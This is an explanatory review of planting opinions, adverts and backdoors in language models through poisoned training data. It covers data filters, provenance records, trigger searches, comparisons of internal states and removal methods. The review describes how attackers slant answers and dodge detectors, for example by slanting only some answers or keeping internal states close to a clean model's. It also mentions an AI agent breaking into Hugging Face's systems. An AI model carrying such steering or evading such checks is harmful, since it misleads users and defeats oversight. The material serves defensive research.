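Removing poisoned examples before training avoids having to repair or retrain the model. These examples are hard to find because they may have nothing visibly wrong with them. An answer that reports criticism of Biden's health plan could be slanted, or it could accurately describe what critics think. If 500 answers about Biden all mention his critics, somebody probably planned it, but most filters check one example at a time.

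### Fluency

A perplexity filter discards text to which a language model assigns low probability, so it suits poison that contains odd strings or misplaced phrases. *On the Exploitability of Instruction Tuning* compared the average perplexity of three versions of 5,200 training answers. The average was 3.90 for the originals, 7.38 for answers with "at McDonald's" inserted at random, and 4.86 for answers in which GPT-3.5 Turbo had included the brand. Shu and colleagues didn't test a filter, and averages don't give a detection rate, but a threshold strict enough to catch most of the GPT-3.5 answers would probably remove many clean ones too.

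Two other measures ranked the poisoned versions in the opposite order. One estimates how closely an answer's meaning relates to its question. The originals scored 0.62, the crude insertions 0.58 and the fluent adverts 0.51. The other, MAUVE, compares two sets of text and gives 1 if they match. Compared with the originals, the crude insertions scored 0.96 and the fluent adverts 0.80. The crude insertions left the rest of each answer intact, while GPT-3.5 wrote each fluent advert as a new answer around the brand. MAUVE needs a trusted set for comparison, though, and a developer who receives only the poisoned dataset doesn't have the originals.

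In *Cascading Adversarial Bias from Injection to Distillation in Language Models*, the poisoned answers, which advertised an invented company called Gibble, were more predictable than the benign examples, with an average perplexity of 7.8 compared with 14.1. A filter that removes high-perplexity text would therefore have removed benign examples first. One likely reason for the gap is that a language model wrote the adverts, while the benign answers came from a mix of older datasets. The two groups also covered different tasks, which could account for part of it. Flagging unusually predictable text instead wouldn't help much, because many instruction datasets, including Alpaca, consist of answers written by a model.

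### Answer quality

Yan and colleagues had more success with a filter that rates how well each answer fits its question. The hidden instruction isn't in the dataset, so an answer that criticises OpenAI when nobody asked for criticism looks slightly worse. ChatGPT rated all 52,002 examples, and the developer kept only those above a threshold taken from earlier work on data quality.

The table shows roughly how many of the 520 poisoned examples remained in each filtered dataset, calculated from the dataset's size and poisoning rate. The second column shows how much lower, on average, GPT-4 graded the teacher's answers to the test questions when the teacher received the hidden instruction.

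| Topic and slant | Fall in teacher's grade | Poisoned examples kept | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, criticism | 2.4 | 3 | 0.5% |
| Joe Biden, criticism | 2.1 | 14 | 3% |
| OpenAI, praise | 1.1 | 12 | 2% |
| Abortion, criticism | 0.8 | 64 | 12% |
| Abortion, praise | 0.6 | 83 | 16% |
| Joe Biden, praise | 0.6 | 106 | 20% |

The filter also kept about 18% of the honest examples, so for the last two rows it did no better than deleting examples at random. It removed nearly all the poisoned examples when the slant clearly lowered the quality of the answers, and much less when the slant was mild. Yan and colleagues say that filtering greatly reduces the poisoning rate, which is true of the first three rows and of their code-insertion attack, where about six poisoned examples survived. But the rate fell only from 1% to 0.70% for criticism of abortion, and it rose to 1.14% for praise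 of Biden.

In models trained on the filtered data, the four attacks that lost nearly all their poisoned examples had little effect beyond what a clean model showed. The other three were weaker than before but still worked. The weakening of the attack that praised Biden can't be due to a lower poisoning rate, but it may be due to the fall in the number of poisoned examples from 520 to about 106.

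Discarding 82% of the honest data may not do much harm. Yan and colleagues cite other work in which a small, high-quality dataset was enough for instruction tuning. The loss could matter more for subjects that the data barely covers. At the average rate, only about one of Alpaca's seven honest examples about Biden would survive the filter to offset any poisoned ones that got through. A developer could also throw away all the answers and have a trusted model write new ones. Yan and colleagues mention this option but didn't test it, because it might change the quality of the data too much.

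### Bias detectors and general-purpose judges

Chaudhari and colleagues also tried three existing bias detectors on the Gibble adverts, comparing them with clean answers to the same requests.

| Detector | What it looks for | Poisoned answers | Clean answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | Hateful or offensive language | 0% | 0% |
| Regard | Negative attitudes, especially towards social groups | 32.9% negative | 61.4% negative |
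| Honest | Hurtful phrases from a list | 0.008 | 0.006 |

Toxicity and Honest were unlikely to detect the poisoned examples, because an advert for a shop contains no insults. They might also miss a polite but slanted answer about a politician.

On Regard, the poisoned answers looked less biased than the clean ones. Many of the requests were probably complaints about products. An accurate summary would repeat the complaints, while the adverts added a cheerful suggestion. A filter that removed negative answers would therefore have discarded clean ones about twice as often as poisoned ones. The score is weak evidence about any single answer, but a gap of 28 points between two batches of answers to the same requests justifies a closer look. A developer could make this comparison by having a trusted model answer a sample of a supplier's questions.

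In the last check, a judge model, Qwen2 with 32 billion parameters, rated each example from 1 (minimal bias) to 10 (extreme bias). Its instructions covered many kinds of bias, because a developer wouldn't know which kind to expect. The adverts got low scores, and Chaudhari and colleagues couldn't distinguish the spread of these scores from the spread for clean examples of five other tasks, such as summarising news articles. This was a hard test, since the attackers had already used a smaller Qwen2 model to find and tone down obvious bias. A judge from a different model family might have done better.

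The judge also had no standard for what suits each task. Suggesting another shop is normal in shopping advice but out of place in a summary of someone's review. Chaudhari and colleagues therefore propose that developers write rules for each task, give each task its own judge model, and have people review whatever the judge flags. For example, the rules for product reviews could forbid suggesting alternatives, and the rules for programming could list the approved code libraries.

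They didn't test this proposal, and they accept that a determined attacker might get round it. It seems promising for narrow tasks, where a developer can say what doesn't belong in an answer. Open questions are harder, because no sensible rule would forbid criticism in an analysis of a health plan, and an answer to "Which running shoes should I buy?" has to name a brand.

### Comparing whole datasets

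Counting the examples that mention a name can reveal some poisoning that isn't visible in any single example. Adding the 520 poisoned examples to Alpaca raises the number that mention Biden from seven to about 527. Even the smallest attack Yan and colleagues tried, with 26 examples, raises it to 33. If a dataset of this kind normally has about seven such examples, chance alone would usually change that number by only two or three. A developer could compare the counts for every name with those in an earlier version of the dataset or in another supplier's data.

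A high number of mentions doesn't prove an attack, because a dataset collected during an election will mention the candidates more often. Average sentiment is a second clue. Suppose a judge model scores answers about a city's mayor from −5 to +5. Honest answers average +1 with a standard deviation of 2, and an attacker's answers average 0 with the same standard deviation. The two groups overlap so much that a filter set to discard the most negative 5% of honest answers would catch only about 13% of the attacker's.

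The average of many answers varies much less than a single score. If a supplier provides $n$ answers about the mayor, all of them slanted, the shift in their average, measured in standard errors, is

$$z = \frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sigma} = \frac{\sqrt{n}}{2},$$

where $\delta = 1$ is the size of the slant and $\sigma = 2$ is the standard deviation. With 26 answers the shift is about 2.5 standard errors, and with 100 it is 5. If half the supplier's answers about the mayor are honest, the shift is half as large.

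The developer doesn't know that the mayor is the target, so they have to check every subject. Among 5,000 unpoisoned subjects, about 30 would fall 2.5 standard errors below their expected average by chance. A cutoff of four standard errors would avoid nearly all of these false alarms, but would miss most attacks of this strength that used fewer than 64 answers. Sentiment is therefore a weaker signal than the count when an attacker adds examples about a rarely mentioned subject. It is more useful when the attacker slants existing answers, because the count doesn't change.

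Grouping examples by task can also help find poisoned ones. In the attack on product reviews, the teacher's ordinary data included no review summaries, so a developer who sorted the examples by task would have found 25 summaries that all promoted the same company.

Draganov and colleagues tested dataset-level checks on an attack that is easier to detect, in which a fixed, unusual word marks the poisoned examples. Comparing each word's frequency with its frequency in ordinary Alpaca data caught every poisoned example and flagged no clean ones. In another check, a judge model looked for suspicious themes in 1,000 examples, then removed whatever matched them. This also caught every poisoned example, but wrongly flagged 6% of the clean ones. A politician's name is harder to interpret than an unusual word, because it also belongs in clean data.

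Any such comparison needs a standard for normal data. NIST's taxonomy of attacks (2025) cites a result that backdoors can't be distinguished from natural features of the data without further assumptions about the attack. For example, an unpoisoned collection of opinion columns might be as hostile to Biden as a poisoned dataset. The taxonomy also cites an impossibility result for defences against "subpopulation" poisoning, which targets a group of similar inputs, much as a topic trigger does.

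Draganov and colleagues tried 11 data-level defences, and none consistently stopped a planted preference, so developers need to test the trained model as well as its data.

### Records of where the data came from

NIST's security guidance also suggests limiting who can change training data and keeping verifiable records of its origin and integrity. For data that developers download from the web, it recommends cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and almost any change to the file produces a different code. The provider publishes the hashes, and the developer checks each download against them. This guards against someone who buys an expired web domain on a dataset's list of sources and replaces its pages. It can't detect poisoning that was already in a file when the provider calculated its hash.

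OWASP (2026) published the current edition of its top ten risks for language model applications in August. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists supply chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, each one place lower than in the 2025 edition. The 2025 entry on poisoning recommends vetting data suppliers rigorously and tracking dataset changes with version control. It also suggests keeping a bill of materials, a machine-readable inventory of a model's data and components that records where they came from and how they changed.

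Version control would show that someone had replaced 520 of Alpaca's answers after its release. It wouldn't expose slanted answers that a contractor was paid to write from the start, because the record would correctly name the contractor, the supplier and the date, and every hash would match. Similarly, records of distilled data can name the teacher model without showing that it is steered.

Labeling each example with an identifier for its author makes the other checks more useful, because a developer can then compare individual contributors as well as whole datasets. Twenty-six hostile answers about Biden are easier to notice among one person's 200 contributions than among all 52,000 examples.

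Records also help if the problem is discovered only after release. NIST describes "poison forensics", which traces a model's bad behaviour back to the training examples that caused it. Once a developer has found a few of those examples, the records show who supplied them and what else came from the same source. The developer can then check or remove all of that data before training a replacement.

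## Detecting a steered model and removing the steering

Most people who use a model never see its training data, so they can only test the finished model. A customer who rents access can send it questions and read the answers. Someone who has downloaded it can also inspect its weights, and may have a clean model from the same family to compare it with. Even then, a planted opinion is hard to find if the tester doesn't already suspect what it is about.

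### Swapping in suspect names

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov designed a test for someone who can only send articles to a summariser and read the summaries. The tester doesn't need to know whether the attacker wanted praise, insults or something else, but does need a list of possible triggers. The two researchers expect the trigger to be a name, because the attacker wants the spin to affect articles that other people write. The test works as follows:

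1. The tester has the model summarise a set of ordinary articles.
2. The tester puts one suspect name into every article and has the model summarise them again.
3. A sentence encoder, a model that gives texts with similar meanings similar vectors, converts every summary to a vector. The tester measures the distance between the two summaries of each article.
4. The average distance over all the articles is the score for that name.
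5. After repeating this for every name on the list, the tester looks for names with unusually high scores.

To decide what counts as unusual, let $x$ be a name's score and $M$ the median score of all the names. The median absolute deviation, or MAD, is the median distance of the scores from $M$. The anomaly index is

$$\frac{x - M}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}},$$

and the test flags any name whose index is above 2.24. The constant 1.4826 makes the MAD comparable to a standard deviation when the scores follow a normal distribution. A standard deviation would be a poor choice here, because one extreme score would inflate it and make the trigger look less unusual. Suppose the median score is 0.30 and the MAD is 0.02. A name that scores 0.35 has an index of 1.7 and passes, while one that scores 0.40 has an index of 3.4 and fails.

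Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried the test on three summarisers that they had spun in different ways, all with "Twitter" as the trigger. The test picked out Twitter from a list of 40 large American companies. Facebook also had a high index, probably because the model represents the two names similarly. A list that lacks the real trigger but includes a similar name might therefore still help the tester find it.

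The threshold is fairly loose. If the scores of harmless names follow a normal distribution, about one name in 80 will exceed 2.24 by chance, so a list of 40 names would produce a false alarm in roughly four out of ten clean models. The distance also shows only that the summaries changed, and a clean model might have good reason to write a different summary when a famous name appears. A tester who finds an outlier should therefore score the sentiment of the summaries before drawing any conclusion.

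The test suits summarisers better than chatbots. A summary of an article about a factory closure should say much the same thing whichever company owns the factory, but the answer to a question about a politician's health plan should change if a tester changes the politician's name. A tester also can't work a subject like abortion into an article about football. Long lists of names take a lot of computation too. Testing 40 names on the 11,000 test articles from the main spinning experiments would require about 450,000 summaries.

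An attacker who knows about the test can train the model to keep its summaries similar with and without the trigger. One term in the spinning loss already does this, but giving it more weight also weakens the spin. At the most cautious setting Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried, only 40.8% of summaries with the trigger were positive, about the same as for a clean model. At a less cautious setting, 61.2% were positive, but summaries without the trigger became much more negative, which a tester could also notice. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov don't report running the test on either model.

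### Looking for subjects on which one model stands alone

A tester who doesn't suspect any particular name can ask about many subjects and look for odd answers. Min, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *Propaganda via AI?*, automated this with RAVEN, a method for finding questions that one model always answers the same way while other models answer differently.

RAVEN still needs a list of subjects to test, but they don't have to be ones already under suspicion. Min and colleagues chose 12 sensitive topics, such as vaccination, immigration policy and Tesla, and paired each with three viewpoints or aspects. They wrote ten prompts for each pair, 360 in total, and collected six answers to each prompt from every model.

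GPT-4o-mini then sorted each set of six answers into groups with the same meaning, putting two answers together if each implied the other. If $P(c)$ is the share of the answers in group $c$, the semantic entropy is

$$SE = -\sum_c P(c)\log P(c).$$

Suppose a tester asks six times whether a city should build more housing. If all six answers express the same view, the entropy is 0. If five agree and one differs, it is 0.45 (using natural logarithms). An even split between two views gives 0.69, and six different views give 1.79.

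Min and colleagues treated an entropy of 0.3 or less as suspicious. Six answers meet this threshold only if they all agree, because a single different answer raises the entropy to 0.45. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by having the model slant only some of its answers to the same question.

Next, RAVEN compares the model's most common answer with those of the other models. The suspicion score is

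$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{confidence} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\text{divergence},$$

where confidence is 1 if the entropy is 0, and divergence is the share of the other models whose answers differ in meaning. A score above 0.5 counts as suspicious. A model that gives the same answer six times already has 0.5 from its confidence, so disagreement with even one other model is enough to flag it. The strongest cases that Min and colleagues published were less marginal, since at least three of the four other models disagreed.

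The detection method RAVEN was tested on planted opinions using four small models fine-tuned on 100 hostile answers about a public figure and 100 ordinary answers about other subjects. After fine-tuning, 73% to 88% of the models' answers about this person were negative. RAVEN gave the four models average scores between 86.5 and 91.7 out of 100. But the person was already on RAVEN's list of topics, so the experiment doesn't show that the method would find a target nobody had thought of.

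#### Planted bias or ordinary bias?

RAVEN also gave high scores to models that Min and colleagues hadn't altered. It flagged answers from five ordinary models on nine of the 12 topics. GPT-4o scored 100 for answering firmly that a cautious climate policy would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings. Mistral-7B scored 100 for answering that there were no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines. The unaltered Llama 3.1 scored 85 on a question about the public figure that the planted attacks targeted, while the version trained to give hostile answers averaged 87.5.

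Min and colleagues call all of these cases semantic backdoors because their definition includes biases that nobody planted. They acknowledge that planted and unplanted biases are difficult to tell apart. Nothing in their results suggests that anyone planted GPT-4o's views on climate policy, which could just as well come from its ordinary training data or its developer's choices about how to handle the subject.

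Comparing a model with others lets RAVEN separate unusual opinions from common ones. If every model is slightly positive about a popular public figure, RAVEN treats this as a general bias and doesn't flag it. But the same rule could hide an attack if several models learned a slant from the same poisoned web pages or the same steered teacher model. Their answers would match, and a clean model might look unusual.

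### Searching for the trigger with the model's weights

Someone who has downloaded a model can run it millions of times and calculate how its outputs depend on its inputs. Hughes and colleagues used the *ToxScreen* models to test whether this access is enough to find a trigger. Their tester knows the kind of behaviour to look for, such as a failure to refuse harmful requests, but has no training data or clean version of the model.

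The simplest way to find a trigger is to try a long list of strings. Hughes and colleagues took about 24,000 random tokens, added the real trigger, and inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts. They ranked the candidates by how often the planted behaviour appeared. The real trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17.

This was easier than a real search because the trigger was certain to be on the list and the researchers inserted each candidate at the position they had used in training. A real tester could cover every one-token trigger, such as the "pls" used in many of these models, by trying each token in the model's vocabulary. But 24,000 tokens make 576 million ordered pairs, so finding even a two-token trigger this way would be impractical.

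That a candidate ranks first also means little if many other strings trigger the planted behaviour. In one model that labelled prompts as safe or unsafe, 97% of the random candidates produced the wrong label. In another model, backdoored to comply with harmful requests, the real trigger ranked only 345th.

The second method, greedy coordinate gradient search, doesn't need a list. It starts with an arbitrary string of five tokens, uses gradients to estimate which replacements would make the target behaviour more likely, tries the best ones, and repeats this up to 300 times. Hughes and colleagues tried this method and variants that also aimed at a particular behaviour, such as negativity. None of them found a planted trigger. They found other strings that made the models misbehave, known as jailbreaks, because the search favours any string that produces the behaviour, not just the attacker's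 trigger.

To separate triggers from jailbreaks, Hughes and colleagues measured how a string affects the weights' control over a behaviour. Let $B$ measure how strongly the model's internal state points in a direction associated with that behaviour, such as refusal. They calculated $\sigma_1$, which measures how much a small change in the input can alter the effect of the weights on $B$. For a candidate string $c$, they compared the values with and without it:

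$$\rho(c) = \frac{\sigma_1(\text{prompt with } c)}{\sigma_1(\text{prompt without } c)}.$$

A planted trigger tends to bypass the weights that normally control the behaviour, which lowers the ratio. Most jailbreak strings had ratios above 0.80, while nearly all the planted triggers had lower ratios. But the published comparison averages over different attacks, so it doesn't show how well this works for opinion steering.

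#### When there is no string to find

Hughes and colleagues call steering a model to criticise Elon Musk the stealthiest attack in *ToxScreen*, because searching for tokens can't reveal it and testers can't find it unless they already suspect that it involves Musk. They also ran a search for strings on these models, but they discuss its results only for other attacks.

A better search wouldn't solve the problem, because ranking candidates requires a judge that measures hostility towards a particular person, and the tester has to choose that person first. A tester who already suspects that Musk is the target can ask the model a few dozen questions about him. At hostility rates of 55% to 100%, the answers would reveal the bias.

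Testing related subjects can sometimes reveal a backdoor. The *ToxScreen* backdoor that stopped a model from refusing requests that mentioned Biden also worked with Trump and Obama, so a tester could have found it with any of these names. Planted opinions may spread less easily to related subjects. The hostility to Biden that Yan and colleagues planted in Alpaca hardly affected its answers about Trump.

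Steering may also affect ordinary test scores. Models trained to be gloomy or hostile to Musk scored higher on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, than clean models trained on the same ordinary data. The largest differences were about 10%. Hughes and colleagues suggest monitoring such scores for signs of tampering, but the tester in their scenario has no clean model to compare with and would take a high truthfulness score as a good sign.

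### Recovering triggers from memorised examples

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a Microsoft scanner that gets its list of candidate strings from the model itself. It relies on the tendency of language models to memorise parts of their training data:

1. The scanner gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message, and generates 510 continuations with different sampling settings. Many of them closely resemble examples from the model's fine-tuning data. In the backdoored models, the poisoned examples came out more accurately than the clean ones.
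2. It groups similar continuations and looks for sequences of characters that appear in at least a third of a group. The recurring text from the largest group may contain the trigger.
3. It cuts this text into short strings, puts each one in front of ordinary prompts, and looks for three signs of a trigger. The model pays little attention to the string while it processes the rest of the prompt, its output becomes more predictable, and the output differs from what it would normally write.

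The scanner doesn't have to recover the whole trigger. In one very small model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. The trade publication AI News reports that the scanner produced no false alarms on 13 clean models. In a harder test, where the planted behaviour was writing insecure code, it recovered working triggers for most of the backdoored models.

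The method probably would not find a topic trigger. Bullwinkel and colleagues define a trigger as text contained in the input, and AI News notes that context-dependent triggers may be harder to reconstruct. The first two steps could still help, since a model that had memorised hundreds of hostile answers about Biden might reproduce some of them, and his name would recur.

The third step is a bigger problem. In the simplest test, the trigger makes the model ignore the user's request and output a fixed sentence, so its attention and output change sharply. A model writing a slanted analysis of Biden's health plan has to use both the name and the rest of the question, and slanted answers can be as varied as fair ones. Bullwinkel and colleagues found weaker signs in the models that wrote insecure code, whose output also has to fit the request.

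A backdoored model also might not memorise its poisoned examples. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tried the scanner on a model they had backdoored themselves and found only weak evidence that it had memorised them.

In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues tried to use a backdoor's known behaviour to find its trigger, which was defined by its meaning. They searched for changes to the model's internal state that would produce the behaviour without the trigger, then checked which concepts those changes resembled. The method recovered the triggers of toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

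### Comparing the model's internal states with a copy's

Haselhorst and colleagues developed a method that suits topic triggers better. The tester needs the suspect model's weights and a public model assumed to be clean, but doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

The tester trains the public model to copy the suspect's internal states on about 10,000 ordinary user prompts. If $h_l(x)$ is the internal state at layer $l$ after the model has read prompt $x$, training minimises

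$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \sum_l \left\| h_l^{\text{copy}}(x) - h_l^{\text{suspect}}(x) \right\|^2,$$

where $N$ is the number of prompts. Few of these prompts should activate a backdoor, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour but not the planted one. The tester then gives both models a wide range of new prompts and looks for those on which their internal states still differ.

Haselhorst and colleagues used 518 groups of ten prompts. Claude wrote them without knowing about the backdoors, although the researchers specified a few groups close to the triggers. One of their test models quoted Voldemort whenever a user sounded obsessed with Harry Potter. None of the 518 groups contained that exact trigger, but the group about Harry Potter ranked first, and a group about obsession with other fictional series also stood out. Someone reading the top of the ranking could have guessed the trigger.

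Another test model favoured redistribution, but only when a prompt both claimed a connection to the US federal government and asked for a policy position. The table compares this backdoor with the three others that the team planted. The ranking score covers the top ten groups and would be 1 if the most relevant groups came first. The last two columns show how many standard deviations the difference between the models' internal states rose above its average on harmless prompts. Near misses are prompts that resemble the trigger but shouldn't activate the backdoor.

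| Planted behaviour | Ranking score | Random ranking | Trigger prompts | Near misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voldemort quotes for obsessed fans | 0.74 | 0.01 | 204.3 | 3.7 |
| Sexist answers to racist prompts | 0.54 | 0.02 | 10.4 | 0.5 |
| Romantic replies to distressed users | 0.62 | 0.02 | 7.7 | 0.9 |
| Political slant for federal staff | 0.32 | 0.02 | 7.0 | 3.7 |

The method found the neighbourhood of the political slant far better than chance, but the slant was the hardest of the four to find. It was also the closest to stance steering, though its trigger was narrower than a politician's name. The copy can only miss a behaviour that its training prompts don't activate. If those prompts include enough questions about Biden, the copy may learn the slant too, and the difference between the copy and the original would disappear. A tester could reduce this risk by leaving out all prompts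 about well-known people and companies.

Haselhorst and colleagues also tested whether two Chinese models responded unusually to politically sensitive prompts about China. The signal was clear for Qwen2.5, at 5.0 standard deviations, and weak for DeepSeek, at 0.9. The researchers stress that their comparison can't establish whether a developer installed the behaviour deliberately, a limitation it shares with RAVEN.

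#### Can an attacker hide the difference?

An attacker might train the steered model to keep its internal states close to those of the public model. Haselhorst and colleagues tried this with the Harry Potter backdoor, which had worked every time before, and found that it became weaker. They conclude that an attacker can't suppress the signal without sacrificing the behaviour.

That conclusion may be too optimistic for planted opinions. In one tested setting, the backdoor still worked 48% of the time, but the Harry Potter group fell from first place to 31st, so someone who read only the top ten groups would have missed it. An attacker can influence opinion without slanting every answer. The attack on Alpaca made 44.5% of answers about Biden negative, a similar rate.

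Hughes and colleagues had more success with similar training, which penalised any change in the model's internal states and outputs on clean prompts. When the trigger was present, the planted gloominess still appeared in 79% to 93% of answers from their two smallest usable models, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 4B. The same training ruined an 8B model, so the method isn't reliable for attackers. They don't report whether the attacks escaped detection. Running the copying test on these models would help settle that.

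### Instructions, retraining and pruning

A tester who suspects steering can often switch to another model. Removing the steering matters more when the model has skills that would be expensive to replace.

The easiest remedy is to add an instruction to avoid bias. Yan and colleagues found that this had almost no effect on their poisoned Alpaca models, but in GPT-3.5 Turbo it reduced the share of hostile answers about Biden from 29% to 12%. The difference may be because Alpaca is weak at following instructions about tone.

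Retraining is more thorough. Fine-tuning on clean summaries removed most of the spin that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov had planted, but some attacks only become active when a user fine-tunes the model. CROW is a form of fine-tuning designed to remove backdoors. As Das and colleagues explain, it relies on the observation that a model's internal state usually changes consistently from one layer to the next, but fluctuates more when the input triggers a backdoor. CROW fine-tunes the model to make the changes more consistent. A simple penalty of this kind is

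$$\sum_l \big(1 - \cos(h_l, h_{l-1})\big),$$

which is zero when the states of neighbouring layers all point in the same direction. The user doesn't need to know the trigger or the payload.

Das and colleagues applied CROW to their steered Llama 2 models, along with CleanGen, which uses another model to correct the answers. The table shows the results for Virtual Prompt Injection, their most effective attack. Each number is the judge's negativity score, from 0 to 1, averaged over the four poisoning rates. The clean model scored 0.13.

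| Topic | Training answers | No defence | CROW | CleanGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | Slanted only | 0.23 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| Joe Biden | Slanted only | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI | Slanted only | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Abortion | Ordinary, then slanted | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.13 |
| Joe Biden | Ordinary, then slanted | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.12 |
| OpenAI | Ordinary, then slanted | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.15 |

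CROW clearly reduced the hostility in only one of the six rows, and in some models it seems to have increased it. When all the training examples were poisoned and each gave an ordinary answer followed by a slanted one, negativity about Biden rose from 0.45 to 0.67.

Das and colleagues conclude that both methods can mitigate these backdoors, but with a tradeoff. For CROW, this conclusion holds for the other attacks but not for Virtual Prompt Injection. After ordinary fine-tuning on Llama 2's own slanted answers at a poisoning rate of 100%, CROW lowered the score from 0.44 to 0.13 on Biden and from 0.58 to 0.10 on OpenAI.

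Both attacks use topic triggers and were about equally strong at that rate, so neither the kind of trigger nor the strength of the attack explains why CROW removed only one. They differ in which model wrote the slanted answers (GPT-4 or Llama 2 itself) and perhaps in details of the training. Testing CROW on two models trained the same way, but on slanted answers from different sources, would help show whether the source matters.

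CROW also damaged the models. The clean Llama 2 scored 46% on the MMLU exam. After CROW, the models with Virtual Prompt Injection averaged 40% or 33%, depending on the format of the training answers. Those trained on Llama 2's own answers averaged 32%, and those steered towards criticism with DPO averaged 29%. The reported results don't include a clean Llama 2 treated with CROW, so it isn't clear how much of the damage CROW would do to any model and how much comes from removing the steering.

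On models steered towards praise, CROW sometimes left answers more negative than the clean model's. Das and colleagues describe this as effectively inserting a negative backdoor, which overstates the result. For the attack with several trigger words, CROW raised the average negativity score from about 0.12 to about 0.15, only 0.02 above the clean model's. For the DPO attack, the score after CROW reached 0.19 in one format, but the attack itself had already made answers slightly more negative.

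Pruning deletes parts of the network in the hope that a backdoor depends on a few of them while general ability is spread across many. Hughes and colleagues found some support for this in models trained to stop refusing harmful requests. Pruning half of the attention heads cut the attack's success rate from about 21% to 10%, and pruning half of another type of layer cut it to about 7%. The models kept about three-quarters of their MMLU score.

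Pruning worked less well on models trained to give negative answers when a prompt contained a trigger. Pruning half of the same parts lowered the success rate from 46% to about 26%, a relative drop of about 43%, but MMLU also fell from 58% to about 44%. Because guessing scores 25% on MMLU, the model lost about 42% of its score above chance. When the researchers pruned 90%, the success rate rose to between 61% and 81%, while MMLU fell to the level of guessing. They interpret this as the backdoor surviving and sometimes growing stronger, but the judge may also have been labelling incoherent text as negative.

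### Replacing suspicious words with a second model's

CleanGen leaves the suspect model unchanged and corrects its answers as it writes them. It runs a second model, the reference, on the same text and compares the probabilities that the two models give to each new token $w$. A simple way to express the comparison is the ratio

$$\frac{P_{\text{suspect}}(w)}{P_{\text{reference}}(w)}.$$

A very high ratio is a sign that the token belongs to a planted behaviour, so CleanGen replaces it with the reference model's output. Suppose a steered model is describing a politician's record and gives "failed" a probability of 30%, while the reference model gives it 1%. The ratio is 30, so CleanGen would probably replace the word. If the probabilities for "proposed" are 50% and 40%, the ratio is close to 1 and CleanGen keeps the word. The method doesn't require anyone to identify the politician or define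 a biased answer.

This worked on every attack that Das and colleagues tested. Average negativity fell to 0.13 or 0.14 for all the attacks that planted criticism, almost exactly the clean model's level. MMLU scores stayed between about 44% and 48%, so the models kept their abilities. However, the user has to keep two models in memory, which Das and colleagues estimate doubles the computing needed.

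These conditions were very favourable, however, because the reference model was the clean Llama 2 from which the researchers had made all the steered models. Each steered model differed from it only in what the extra training had changed, so unusual words were easy to spot. Someone who has the clean original could often just use it instead. CleanGen would be more valuable if the suspect model had a useful skill that the original lacked, but MMLU doesn't measure whether CleanGen would preserve such a skill.

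A user without the original model would need a reference model from another source. Unrelated models often prefer different words for harmless reasons, so CleanGen might replace many words that have nothing to do with steering. It also can't correct a slant that the reference model shares, which could happen if both models learned from the same steered teacher.

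## Cases outside the laboratory and effects on readers

As of December 2026, there appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone releasing a language model with deliberately planted opinions or adverts, except as a demonstration. One paper reports that such models were for sale but gives no verifiable evidence. In the well-documented incidents, people slanted chatbots' answers by other means, such as filling the web with articles or changing a system prompt.

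### The report from underground markets

Guo, Tang and Huang (2025), in *Attacking LLMs and AI Agents*, say they first discovered what they call "advertisement embedding attacks" by watching criminals in underground markets distribute modified models that steer users to gambling websites. They describe this in one sentence, without naming a model or market, publishing a sample, or saying how many models they saw.

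The only source they cite for this claim is a demonstration by a company that was building a tool to prove where models come from. *PoisonGPT* describes how Huynh and Hardouin edited GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, to name Yuri Gagarin as the first man to land on the moon. They uploaded it to Hugging Face in 2023 under a misspelling of its real maker's name. On a test for toxic language, its accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%. This shows that a modified model can pass for a genuine one, but the article doesn't mention gambling or underground markets.

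Guo and colleagues' own experiments show only that the attack takes little computing power. Fine-tuning Llama 3, Mistral 7B and Phi-3 on false and hateful answers took an hour on one consumer graphics card, and the models repeated those answers almost every time. The report about gambling sites may well be true, since the sites' owners have an obvious motive, but it needs at least one published model as evidence.

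### What turns up on model-sharing sites

The documented attacks through model-sharing sites target the user's computer rather than the model's answers. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI privacy tool reached Hugging Face's list of trending projects, with over 200,000 downloads. According to HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026), it came with a script that installed password-stealing software on Windows machines.

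The Next Web (2026) reports that the security company Protect AI scanned more than four million models on Hugging Face and found about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 of them. The article's examples involve hidden code that gives an attacker control of a machine. Two months later, an AI agent broke into part of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports no evidence that the intruder altered any public model.

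These scans are weak evidence that steered models are rare. Scanners can recognise files containing malicious code, but a steered model contains only numbers, like any other model. The scanner that recovers triggers from memorised examples doesn't show how common steered models are either, since *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (Microsoft, 2026) describes tests only on clean models and ones Microsoft had backdoored itself. A model that was slightly unfair to one politician could probably stay online for years without anyone reporting it.

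### Slanted models without a known attacker

Training data has already tilted the answers of commercial models, though perhaps nobody intended it. Waight and colleagues searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for long passages that matched news scripted or selected by the Chinese state. They found matches in 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, which is about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders and institutions, the rate was between 3% and 24%, depending on the keyword.

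Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked those sites would miss most of this text. Commercial models were apparently trained on this text too. When given the first ten words of a distinctive phrase from state media, they completed the phrase 3% to almost 10% of the time.

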